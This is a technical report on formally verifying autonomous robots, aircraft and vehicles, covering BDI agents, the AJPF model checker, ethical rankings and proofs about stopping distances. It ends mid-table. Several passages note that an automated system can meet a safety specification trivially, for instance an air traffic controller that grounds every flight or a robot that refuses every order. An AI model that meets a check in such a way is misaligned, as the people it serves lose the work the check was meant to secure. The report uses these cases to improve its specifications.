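The vacuum cleaner and the home assistant have the same level of autonomy but are at opposite extremes of complexity. Scope is a much better guide to complexity here, since complexity never falls as scope rises. These are one group of researchers' judgements about a handful of machines, and the levels are forecasts, so the pattern is only suggestive. A plausible reason for it is that each extra function gives the software more facts to take into account, whereas removing the supervisor from a simple function need not add any.

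This also helps explain why people associate high autonomy with machines that nobody can analyse. Narrowing a robot's scope so that it can work alone, as with a mower inside a fence, leaves fewer situations to check. A robotaxi on public streets has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks in camera images, so its designers use neural networks, which they would need on those streets even with a driver on board.

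### Duties that nobody wrote down

The best argument that the level of autonomy does matter is that much of the specification for work people do now doesn't exist. Fisher and colleagues point out that requirements for aircraft and vehicles usually assume a trained operator who will behave professionally, without spelling out what that involves. If software replaces the operator, its specification will be missing those details.

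One example is a pilot who notices that a wing has come off. No rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice the loss and stop attempting manoeuvres that need two. Pilots also know without a rule that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. An autonomous aircraft lacks this common sense unless someone provides it. Its designers must treat the loss of a wing as a fault, work out how the aircraft could detect it, and rule out later control decisions that depend on the missing wing.

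Leaving out an obvious requirement can make a proof worthless. Suppose an engineer proves that an automated air traffic controller always keeps aircraft apart. Fisher and colleagues observe that the controller could achieve this by grounding every flight. A human controller would never routinely do this, so nobody had a reason to forbid it. The specification for an automated controller must also require a minimum amount of traffic or limit how long an aircraft may wait for clearance.

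To find the missing requirements, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with how people qualify for the same work. Their process covers what a licence tests, which abilities examiners take for granted, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and what the designers of the controls assumed about the person using them. A written exam works for people because they can't memorise every answer and have to reason, but software could store all the answers and still be unable to apply them. Instead of copying the exam, engineers would test the software in scenarios that require the knowledge, or prove that it always acts on a given rule. Some human requirements don't apply to software, such as checks that a pilot isn't impulsive or oversensitive to criticism.

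No list of hazards drawn up in advance is sure to be complete. Fisher and colleagues say that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that won't change during the system's life. An attentive driver provides some protection when that assumption fails, but without one, the model has to cover everything the driver would have handled. The Next Web reported that Waymo paused service in five US cities in May 2026 because its cars had driven into standing water, despite a software recall meant to prevent that. A supervising driver would have had a chance to brake.

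### When nobody can take over

Removing the driver also changes which properties an engineer has to prove. Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when one of its sensors fails.

If a driver must take over, the car has to give a warning, keep driving safely while the driver responds, and release the controls when the driver takes them. Fisher and colleagues note that people can't take control instantly, because they first need to understand the situation. If the driver needs ten seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres with a faulty sensor in that time. An engineer may be able to prove that the car meets its requirements, but the safety of the whole journey still depends on the driver responding within ten seconds, which no proof about the software can establish.

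Warnings also matter at level 2, although the driver should already be watching. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating alleged traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. In a letter, it asked Tesla whether indications of what the car is about to do are accurate, conspicuous and early enough for a driver to supervise safely and intervene.

If nobody can take over, the car has to reach a safe state by itself. In temporal logic, ◇A ("eventually A") means that A is true now or at some later moment. The requirement □(fault → ◇safely stopped), or "always, if there is a fault, the car is eventually safely stopped", is too weak, because a car that drove on for an hour before stopping would satisfy it. The engineer has to add a time limit and require the car to avoid collisions until it stops. Braking at a steady 3 metres per second squared would take ten seconds and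 150 metres, but stopping in a motorway lane may be dangerous, so the car may also have to drive to the shoulder.

| | A driver must take over | Nobody can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Must be accurate, noticeable and early enough | Can't be relied on to make the car safe |
| After a fault | Drive safely until the driver has control | Reach a safe stop within a time limit |
| At the edge of the operational design domain | Hand over before leaving it | Stop or turn back before leaving it |
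| Assumption about the driver | Responds in time | None |

The automatic fallback has to work with whatever parts still function. For a car with 20 components that can fail, this means checking 20 single failures and, if two can fail together, another 190 pairs. The fallback can also create new dangers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS. If a drone loses its signal, it should retrace its path and land. But it could hit the mine's walls or equipment on the way back and, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion, so the team had to analyse the return flight as a hazard too.

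On the other hand, analysing the unsupervised car requires no assumption about a driver's attention or reaction time. People are hard to model, and in Webster and colleagues' study of the Care-O-bot, all the growth in the number of states came from the modelled resident. Removing the supervisor can therefore make one part of the analysis easier, although it still requires assumptions about pedestrians and other drivers. Whether the whole analysis becomes harder depends on how much the supervisor was doing, which for the lawnmower was almost nothing.

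Waymo draws a stronger conclusion about road vehicles. In a post that the news site Electrek quoted in August 2026, the company calls improving a level 2 system until it drives by itself a "false summit". Waymo argues that only a purpose-built system can safely reach mature level 4, and that supervised miles can't reproduce driving with no human in the car. It competes with Tesla, which is attempting what Waymo warns against. The point about supervised miles is sound, because when a supervising driver intervenes, nobody finds out what the car would have done next. But it doesn't show that a driver-assistance system can never become a driverless one. Teslarati cites Tesla's own figure of 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor between January and October 2026. That is a record of unsupervised driving, though far smaller than the 200 million driverless miles Waymo had reached by August.

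### Reactions, rules and principles

Since level of autonomy is a poor guide to which analysis will work, Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers by the kind of decision each makes. The reactions layer responds directly to the surroundings, as an autopilot does when it corrects for a gust of wind. The rules layer follows explicit instructions for normal situations, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer, whose human equivalent pilots call airmanship, deals with exceptional situations where no rule exists or following the rule would do harm.

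For example, a car finds a fallen tree blocking its side of the road. Braking smoothly is a reaction, and staying on the correct side of the road is following a rule. Deciding to cross to the other side, after checking that it is clear, requires a principle about when the car may break that rule. The layers describe kinds of decision, so they need not correspond to three separate pieces of software.

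| Layer | Suitable analysis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Theorem proving about control equations; model checking that includes continuous quantities; testing | Motion has infinitely many possible states |
| Rules | Model checking, theorem proving, automatic checks of the program's code, runtime verification, testing | The number of states can explode |
| Principles | Model checking of programs that reason with explicit beliefs and goals; run-time monitors that block unethical actions | People must agree on the principles and state them precisely |

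Formal methods have been used longest on the rules layer, because rules are close to the logical statements that the tools need. Model checkers have analysed full-scale communication protocols and air traffic control systems. For the reactions layer, model checking soon requires either numerical methods for differential equations or a very coarse model, while theorem provers have handled questions such as whether a controller is stable. Work on the principles layer was much less developed in 2020, when Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it.

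Analysis of the principles layer often has to cover why a system acted as well as what it did. A car might exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because it has concluded that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. If the software is a BDI agent, a program that chooses plans based on explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions, a model checker can examine those reasons directly. For instance, it could check that the car never chooses to speed unless it believes a crash is otherwise unavoidable. If the software has no explicit reasoning about such choices, Fisher and colleagues recommend assessing it in test scenarios instead, which is subject to the usual limits of testing.

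The layers also show more exactly what changes without a human supervisor, who in many machines supplies the principles. A remote pilot whose drone is about to crash can decide to break through a geofence, a virtual boundary that it should never cross, to avoid coming down in a populated area. Without that pilot, somebody has to put this priority into the software beforehand. A vacuum cleaner avoids this problem because it can respond to almost any trouble by switching itself off. An aircraft in flight can't do this, so raising its level of autonomy creates a new and difficult kind of decision to verify.

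The framework is most useful if engineers can separate the layers. If a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking, it may obey traffic rules in practice, but it contains no list of rules to extract and check. Luckcuck recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions and planning in safety-critical systems, with learned components only where they are clearly better suited. The architecture should then keep a mistake in a learned component from spreading to the whole system.

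### What researchers have tried to verify

The survey by Azaiez and colleagues, the largest recent count of research in this area, covers 181 papers selected from 20,764 search results. Of these papers, 130 use model checking and only 31 treat a sub-symbolic component. Work on sub-symbolic components peaked in 2024, with six papers.

Researchers described the robot as a set of states with steps between them in 117 of the papers, and used differential equations in 12. These figures fit the view that formal methods work best on discrete, explicit decisions, but they only count what researchers attempted and don't measure how well it worked. A paper about a toy robot with a dozen states counts as much as one about a machine in daily use. There may be few papers on learned components because the work is difficult, because it is recent, or because researchers preferred to analyse the rules around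 the network. In those papers, researchers used much the same mix of methods as in the others, but more often derived a controller automatically from a specification.

The search by Azaiez and colleagues also affected their result, because it left out two large databases, Scopus and Springer Link, and could take at most 999 results from Google Scholar. They don't break the papers down by level of autonomy, so the survey can't show whether more autonomous robots are harder to verify.

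*A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), an earlier review, gives some indirect evidence. It sorts the difficulties that researchers described in papers from 2007 to 2018. Two came from outside the robot: modelling its surroundings, and providing enough evidence to satisfy regulators and the public. The others came from how engineers had built it, as a reasoning agent, as a team of robots or as a system that adapts or reconfigures itself. The review does not list a high level of autonomy as a difficulty, but both of the outside difficulties are likely to grow when a supervisor leaves, which is the indirect effect described above.

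*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a June 2024 workshop, compares eleven case studies and describes machine learning as "not central" in eight of them. The exceptions are an underwater vehicle that uses neural networks to interpret sonar, a fire-fighting drone that finds flames with cameras, and a nuclear inspection robot, for which the industry's requirements limit the use of machine learning.

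Two of the cases illustrate that human supervision has little to do with whether a robot's behaviour can be proved correct. The debris-collecting satellite arm has no operator in its control loop, yet it has 20 formal requirements, and researchers used Dafny to produce computer-checked proofs about its grasping algorithm. The fire-fighting drone has a human supervisor, but assurance of its learned perception is still an open problem. The satellite arm's proofs also had limits, because experiments on a physical test rig exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

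A subgroup at the workshop also rated the cases from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics:

- how open the surroundings are
- risk
- how much the surroundings, requirements or software will change
- software complexity
- hardware complexity
- perception complexity
- regulation
- uncertainty about the surroundings
- how much control a person can exert
- how quickly a person would have to take over

Only the last two characteristics directly concern how work is divided between human and machine. The cases scored similarly on risk (4 or 5) and change (2 or 3), but their scores for take-over time ranged from 1 to 5. The subgroup suggests rating verification techniques on the same characteristics, so that an engineer can look for a technique whose strengths match the system.

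This would be a useful checklist, but the subgroup calls the ratings subjective, and a different group might score the same robots differently. The cases were also not chosen at random, since most of the participants study formal methods or reasoning agents and brought projects suited to those interests. The eight cases without much machine learning are a poor guide to the vehicles on the roads. The Texas register alone listed more than 2,800 driverless Teslas and Waymos in November 2026. A direct test of whether autonomy makes analysis harder would compare the work of verifying one robot with and without a supervisor, keeping its software and surroundings the same. Neither the surveys nor the workshop made that comparison.

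## What can be proved about decisions made by explicit rules?

Decisions made by explicit rules are the easiest to analyse formally, because an engineer can read the rules and a computer can check them in every situation they distinguish. Much of the research concerns BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents, which reason with explicit beliefs and goals. Researchers have proved that such programs follow aviation rules and that they choose the least bad option when all the options are bad. Most of these proofs cover what the program decides given its beliefs, which can be wrong.

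### How a BDI agent makes a decision

In a robot, a BDI agent usually makes the executive decisions (the high-level choices of goal or plan) and passes them to a control system that works the motors. The agent's beliefs are the statements it currently stores as true, such as "the door is open". Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, stress that these words are metaphors. A belief here is an entry in a list, and the word does not imply that the program has a mind.

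The programmer also supplies plans, each with a trigger, a guard (conditions that must be true before the plan can be used) and a list of deeds. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of a plan for eating. If the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten.

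The agent repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs:

1. It perceives, by reading new sensor reports and messages.
2. It updates its beliefs to match them.
3. It selects a plan whose trigger has occurred and whose guard is true.
4. It commits to that plan, which becomes an intention.
5. It acts, by carrying out the next deed.

Sensors produce measurements, which other software has to turn into beliefs. In Webster and colleagues' example, a sensor reports an aircraft 541.2 feet away, heading 220.8° at 161.3 knots. The agent could store all three numbers, or only the belief that the separation is safe. The belief alone carries less information, but it replaces an unlimited range of measurements with one yes-or-no fact, which makes an exhaustive search possible.

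### Checking the program itself

A program model checker runs the program itself, whereas an ordinary model checker searches a model that an engineer has written. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a program model checker for BDI agents, including those written in Gwendolen, a language designed for verification. It extends Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that runs Java programs on a virtual machine that can save a state and return to it. When a sensor could report either yes or no, AJPF follows one branch, checks the property being verified at each state, then backs up and follows the other. If any branch violates the property, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample.

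*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly for this reason. AJPF checks the same code that the robot will run, so no engineer has to show that a separate model matches it. The check also happens before the robot is switched on and doesn't slow it down.

The checker also needs some model of the agent's surroundings. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid building a detailed one. They work out which reports the program could receive and have the checker try every combination. If a property holds for all of them, it holds however the world behaves. A failure may be due only to an impossible combination, such as a robot being in two rooms at once. The engineer can then exclude that combination with a written assumption, which other people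 can read and challenge.

AJPF's specification language adds these operators to temporal logic:

- **B** p, "the agent believes p", is true if p follows from its stored beliefs.
- **G** p is true if p is one of its goals.
- **I** p, "the agent intends p", is true if p is one of its goals and it has selected a plan that can achieve p.
- **A** p is true if p was the last action to change the surroundings and this agent took it.

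### A worked example: a nuclear inspection robot

Suppose a robot inspects rooms in a nuclear plant and must never intend to enter a room that it believes has high radiation. It has one sensor that can measure the radiation in a room from outside, and another that detects whether the door is open. A programmer writes four plans.

| Plan | Trigger | Guard | Deeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Order to inspect | No belief that radiation is high | Adopt the goal of entering |
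| Refuse | Order to inspect | Belief that radiation is high | Report it and drop the order |
| Drive in | Goal of entering | Belief that the door is open | Drive through the door |
| Wait | Goal of entering | No belief that the door is open | Stay outside for one cycle |

The robot selects one plan per cycle. Drive in and Wait are both ways of pursuing the goal of entering, so the robot intends to enter whenever it selects either. The property is □(**B** high → ¬**I** enter), which means "always, if the robot believes radiation is high, it does not intend to enter". The checker tests this property each time the robot commits to a plan.

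The plans look cautious, but the checker finds a violation in two cycles.

| Cycle | Sensor reports | Plan selected | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radiation low, door closed | Start | Holds |
| 2 | Radiation high, door closed | Wait | Violated |

The robot takes the radiation level into account only when it receives the order. If the level rises while the robot is waiting, the robot still drives in when the door opens.

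A full repair adds the condition "no belief that radiation is high" to the guards of both Drive in and Wait. It also adds a fifth plan, Abandon, which drops the goal of entering and reports the problem if the robot believes that radiation is high. Adding the condition only to Drive in would stop the robot from driving in while it believed that the level was high, but the property would still fail, because the robot would wait at the door until the reading fell.

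Whenever the robot believes that radiation is high, it selects Refuse if it has an order to inspect and Abandon if it has the goal of entering. Neither plan can get it into the room. If it has neither the order nor the goal, it selects no plan for entering. This proves that the property holds for every possible sequence of readings.

The engineer should also check that the robot can do its job, since a robot that refused every order would pass. The property "eventually the robot believes that it is inside" fails if the inputs are arbitrary, because the door might never open. It holds if the engineer assumes the readings stay low and the door opens at some point. Nobody has yet written a plan or a property for radiation that rises after the robot enters.

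As with the Care-O-bot's sensors, each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations. Ten independent inputs give 1,024 combinations per cycle, and twenty give 1,048,576. The cases also multiply with each cycle, so ten inputs over two cycles allow 1,048,576 sequences. A checker doesn't have to follow every sequence to its end, because it can stop following one when it reaches a state it has already examined.

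### The gap between belief and fact

If the radiation sensor breaks and reports a low level everywhere, the robot may receive an order, adopt the goal of entering and drive into a dangerously radioactive room. The theorem still holds, because it only rules out intending to enter a room that the robot believes has high radiation, and the robot never had that belief.

Dennis and colleagues make this limitation part of their method. They replace the usual safety property, □¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens"), with □**B**¬bad ("the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening"). They argue that a guarantee about outcomes would depend on assumptions buried deep in a model, where even the modellers might overlook them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster add that we judge people similarly, generally accepting that someone has behaved safely if they took account of all the information they had and competently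 chose the safest option.

That standard is reasonable for judging a decision, but a robot that meets it can still injure someone. To draw a conclusion about the actual radiation level, the engineer needs two more premises: that the robot believes the level is high whenever it is high, and that the control system never drives the robot in unless the agent has decided to enter. Tests or run-time monitoring of the sensor can support the first premise, and the engineer must then combine these results with the proof about the agent.

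Missing information causes a subtler problem. The guard of Start requires only that the robot has no belief that radiation is high, so if the sensor sends nothing, the guard is true and the robot sets off. A safer guard would require a positive belief that the level is low. The aircraft program in Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* also uses the riskier pattern, concluding that all is well if it does not believe that the aircraft's brakes have failed completely.

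### A pilotless aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The UK's Rules of the Air set out what pilots must do, so they are a natural specification for software that replaces a pilot. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues describe a Gwendolen agent that uses 44 plans to taxi, take off, navigate, avoid other aircraft and land. They used AJPF to check the agent against three rules.

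| Rule | Property that they proved |
|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | Always, if the agent believes that an object is approaching, it believes that its direction is right |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | Always, if the agent believes that it is changing heading near an aerodrome and does not believe that it has been told otherwise, it does not believe that its direction is right |
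| Do not taxi without permission | Always, if the agent believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance |

The rules about turning can conflict when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, and the agent gives priority to avoiding the other aircraft. To test the method, Webster and colleagues removed that priority, so that the aircraft would begin turning right to avoid a collision and then turn left to navigate. The model checker, AJPF, found this error.

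Webster and colleagues then changed the agent to turn left if an oncoming aircraft starts rolling to its left, as a sensible pilot would, because turning right would make a collision more likely. This broke the original rule, so they replaced the property with separate ones for an aircraft that intends to go right, one that intends to go left and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. The proof cannot show whether the exception is justified, and the same people wrote both the exception and the property that permits it.

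In the later study, Webster and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties and a virtual aircraft in a flight simulator. Eight properties came from the Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship, including routine good practice. For example, the agent must keep checking its fuel and must stop trying to complete a mission once it believes the mission is complete.

Three of the collision rules share one formula, so the number 23 slightly overstates the coverage. The formula requires that if the agent believes there is an intruder, the agent eventually believes it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. A route planner handles the right turn, and Webster and colleagues assume that it works correctly. The formula also has no time limit, so an agent that reacted after the collision would satisfy it.

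The most convincing result is that AJPF found a bug nobody had planted. One property required the agent to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that it would never hold an old figure alongside a new one, but the agent sometimes failed to delete one.

| Version of the agent | Result | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Violation | 28 | 5 min 41 s |
| Repaired | No violation | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s |

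The agent received a fuel reading at three points in the flight but deleted the reading at only two, so it could have approved a route using an out-of-date figure. The error had not shown up in the simulated flights because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. The second search took longer because the checker can stop at the first violation it finds, but must examine every reachable state to show that there are none.

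AJPF needed almost 20 seconds per state, whereas the model checker for the Care-O-bot household robot checked about 5,000 states a second. The comparison is rough because the computers and programs differed, but it shows how slow checking real code can be. AJPF's successful run executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions to cover 365 states.

Rules that contain distances need a more detailed model. To check that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues modelled the positions of two aircraft and varied the range of the collision sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps. The rule held at every range. At the longest range, however, the model predicted a minimum separation of 1,129 feet, while the flight simulator gave only 820. Aircraft in the model could change heading instantly. With a realistic turning rate, the predicted separation fell to 929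 feet and the rule still held. The error did not affect the result in this case because even the simulator's figure was 320 feet above the required minimum.

A more detailed model can also make the check less thorough. If the simulated intruder never approaches head-on, the checker never tests how the agent responds to that situation, whereas a simple yes-or-no alarm makes the checker try both cases. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

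None of this proves that the aircraft obeys all the Rules of the Air. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes formalising all of them as impractical, partly because some passages can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. Webster and colleagues cite a master's thesis that expressed sixty of the rules in temporal logic but did not check an aircraft against them.

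### When every option breaks a rule

Sometimes no option satisfies every rule. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* describes an uncrewed aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. A planner offers three routes and labels each with the concerns it might violate, which are ranked from 1 (least serious) to 4.

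| Route | Concerns at risk | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Straight on | Crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent compares the most serious concern on each route and considers numbers and lesser concerns only to break ties, so it turns left. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis and colleagues report a proof that such an agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the same property in terms of violations, saying that the agent violates a principle only when all the other available options are worse.

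"Worse" means worse according to the ranking. The method records whether a route might violate a concern, but not how likely or severe the violation would be, so a remote chance of hitting the crewed aircraft counts as much as a near certainty. The ranking is also easy to get wrong, and a proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed even if the ranking were reversed. In the code printed for the brake-failure example, the ranks are reversed, with the crewed aircraft at 1 and damage to the agent itself at 4. Under the paper's own definition, those numbers would make driving straight at the crewed aircraft the best choice. The agent did turn left, so this is probably just a slip in the printed code.

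*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a real case of this kind. Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The program gave a value of +10 to people being safe and −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to get out. Turning on the lights was a slightly bad means to a very good end, so the program, applying its rules correctly, would not evacuate the house. Dennis and Fisher say that the designers could not at first agree on how to resolve the problem.

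They conclude that people's approval of a set of rules is not enough. They propose checking whether the program follows its ethical theory, and whether it does the right thing in scenarios where people agree on the answer, such as always evacuating in a fire. They describe such a check for an aircraft making an emergency landing with up to four possible sites. Four sites give 15 combinations in which at least one is available, and the model checker confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if there is no empty field. This tests the ranking as well as the code, but only in situations somebody has thought to describe.

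### Why the proofs can cover reasons

As with the speeding car, two inspection robots might drive into a radioactive room for different reasons, one because its sensor wrongly reported a low level and the other because its plans allowed entry despite a high reading. An engineer can tell the two faults apart by looking at the robots' stored beliefs, and would replace the sensor in the first case and rewrite the plans in the second. A proof of □(**B** high → ¬**I** enter) rules out the second fault before the robot is switched on. Fisher, Dennis and Webster regard this distinction between accidental and deliberate danger as the most crucial part of verifying an autonomous system.

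Properties can also require an agent to have a particular aim. Dennis and colleagues give a formula for a rescue robot: **B** found_human → ◇(**B** is_free ∨ **I** make_free). If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them. This excludes a robot that finds someone and moves on, but it does not guarantee a rescue, since the rubble may be too heavy.

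Such a proof is possible because the stored beliefs cause the choice. The agent selects a plan when its beliefs satisfy the plan's guard, so the explanation gives the actual cause rather than a reason made up afterwards. But unless the software also records where the belief came from, "the robot believed that the level was low" doesn't show whether the robot had a good reading, a faulty one or no reading at all.

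### Objections and replies

Writing the rules takes a lot of work. The 44 plans for the pilotless aircraft covered only a simple flight, and somebody had to spell out that an agent should stop pursuing a mission it has completed. With program model checking, nobody has to write a separate model, but somebody still has to write the plans and the properties. Luckcuck describes a tool called FRET that translates engineers' requirements from a restricted form of English into temporal logic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests also translating in the other direction, so that people without mathematical training can check what has been proved. This should catch some mistakes, though Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have missed the flaw in the smart home's rules even in plain language.

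Another objection is that rules are poorly suited to messy tasks, such as recognising a person in a camera image. Supporters of BDI agents mostly accept this and use rules only for executive decisions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that an agent rarely needs exact sensor values, only an alert that some threshold has been crossed. This keeps the agent simple enough to analyse, but whether the alert is right then depends on another component, and that is difficult to establish.

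Because no set of plans covers every situation, the ethical aircraft agent requests new options from an external planner when it has no suitable plan or its current plan isn't working. The proof therefore depends on the planner labelling those options correctly. If the planner doesn't detect people in a field, the agent may land there and still satisfy the theorem. For their prototype, Dennis and colleagues wrote a fixed substitute for each scenario instead of building a general planner.

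Many questions about robots also involve probability, which a yes-or-no proof does not cover. Suppose the inspection robot receives an order to enter a room that has high radiation, the door is open, and each reading has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. With the original plans, one wrong reading sends the robot in, so the risk is 1 in 100. With the repaired plans, it takes two wrong readings in a row, so the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. But if a stuck sensor causes the errors, the second reading will be wrong too, and the risk returns to 1 in 100.

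Probabilistic model checkers can do such calculations for much larger programs. Webster, Fisher and colleagues added probabilities to their aircraft's control system in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) presents an automatic translation of BDI agents into the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. It also proposes that the robot use the translated model while running, to estimate the consequences of its options before choosing one. The results are only as accurate as the probabilities, which someone has to measure or guess.

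Time limits also need different tools, because the temporal logic in AJPF can express the order of events but not the number of seconds between them. Webster and colleagues suggest model checkers such as Uppaal and PRISM, which can handle a requirement like ◇≤5 s avoiding ("the aircraft is avoiding the intruder within five seconds"). That would close the loophole in their collision formula if the model includes realistic sensor and software delays.

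Scale is the hardest objection to answer. If all 23 aircraft properties took as long as the fuel check, checking them all would take nearly two days, and engineers would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever they changed the agent. The aircraft's agent queries its subsystems one at a time, which reduces the number of states to check. A modified version of AJPF can also export a model of the agent to faster checkers. Webster and colleagues' simpler version of the aircraft, written directly for one of these faster checkers, took milliseconds per rule, but that checker's language has no built-in beliefs or intentions. Two days is tolerable for a small agent that makes a few important decisions and rarely changes, but checking time would be a serious obstacle for a home robot with hundreds of plans and weekly updates.

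## What can be proved about automatic motion control?

For some designs, engineers can prove that a robot never drives into anything, however long it runs and whichever route it takes. The proof must cover both the software's choices and the physics of the motion, so it needs different mathematics from the proofs about BDI agents. It also depends on correct figures for quantities such as the robot's weakest braking and the speed of the fastest obstacle.

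### Why a finite list of states is not enough

A hybrid system combines discrete choices with continuous motion. For example, a robot's controller might choose five times a second whether to accelerate, brake or stand still. Between choices, the robot moves according to a differential equation that depends on the latest choice.

The earlier example of a robot that stops near people described distance only as "near" or "far", so it couldn't show whether the robot could brake in time. Adding more positions helps only a little, because distance and speed can each take infinitely many values. A model that records the robot's position only when it makes a choice can also miss collisions between choices. At 1 metre per second, a robot that makes a choice every fifth of a second travels 20 cm between choices, so the model could let it pass through a 10 cm post without recording a collision.

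Whether a hybrid system can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every such system. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) meet the same obstacle when they work backwards from a goal to the starting conditions that guarantee it. They describe this calculation as computationally demanding or undecidable in general for loops, continuous motion and free choices.

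Engineers can still prove particular designs safe. One way is over-approximation, in which they calculate a region that contains every position the robot could reach, and usually some it couldn't. If that region contains no obstacle, the robot can't hit one. Otherwise, the robot may still be safe, but proving it requires a more precise calculation. Another way is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true through every choice and movement.

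According to Kabra and colleagues, some of the available tools accept only simple kinds of motion, and others handle complicated motion but lose precision over long periods. Theorem provers can cover unlimited time and leave quantities such as a train's weight as symbols, but they have generally needed an expert to guide them.

### A safe stopping distance

Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second, makes a choice every 0.2 seconds, and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. In the worst case, it accelerates for the full 0.2 seconds before it starts to brake.

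| Stage | Time | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 0.2 s | from 1 to 1.2 m/s | 0.22 m |
| Braking | 1.2 s | from 1.2 m/s to 0 | 0.72 m |
| Total | 1.4 s | | 0.94 m |

Each distance is the average speed multiplied by the time. The robot may therefore accelerate only if the nearest stationary obstacle is more than 0.94 metres away. An obstacle approaching at 1 metre per second would cover another 1.4 metres before the robot stopped, so the robot would then need more than 2.34 metres.

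The same reasoning works with symbols. If v is the robot's speed, A its maximum acceleration, b its braking, ε the control period and V the obstacle's maximum speed, the gap must be greater than

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) + V(ε + (v + Aε)/b)

The term v²/2b is the distance the robot needs to brake from its present speed. The middle term is the distance that one period of acceleration adds, and the last is how far the obstacle can travel before the robot stops.

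### From a distance to an invariant

For stationary obstacles, a suitable invariant is gap > v²/2b, meaning that the robot always has room to brake. The proof examines the starting state and each choice:

- **Start:** the robot is stopped, so v is 0 and the gap only has to be greater than 0.
- **Standing still:** neither the gap nor the speed changes.
- **Braking:** as the speed falls from v to w, the robot travels (v² − w²)/2b, and the distance it needs for stopping shrinks by exactly the same amount.
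- **Accelerating:** the controller permits this at 1 metre per second only if the gap is more than 0.94 metres. After 0.22 metres, more than 0.72 metres remain, which is the braking distance from the new speed of 1.2.

Since v²/2b is never negative, the gap is greater than zero whenever the invariant holds. The invariant holds at the start and end of every control period, so the argument covers any number of periods without listing states. The robot always has a safe option because the controller may brake at any time.

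If obstacles can move, the invariant becomes gap > v²/(2b) + Vv/b whenever the robot is moving, where v is the robot's speed, b is its braking deceleration and V is the obstacle's maximum speed. If v and V are both 1 metre per second and b is 1 metre per second squared, the gap must exceed 1.5 metres.

### A proof for a ground robot

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved results of this kind for robots that drive in curves. They studied the dynamic window algorithm, a common method of avoiding obstacles. It takes the combinations of speed and turning that the robot can reach in the next moment, discards those from which the robot couldn't stop in time, and picks the best of the rest for reaching the goal. They proved that every remaining combination is safe, so safety doesn't depend on which one the algorithm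 picks.

They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and proved four versions of safety.

| Version | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never hits anything | They never move |
| Passive | It is never moving when a collision happens | They have a known maximum speed |
| Passive friendly | As passive, and it leaves obstacles room to stop | They also have a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time |
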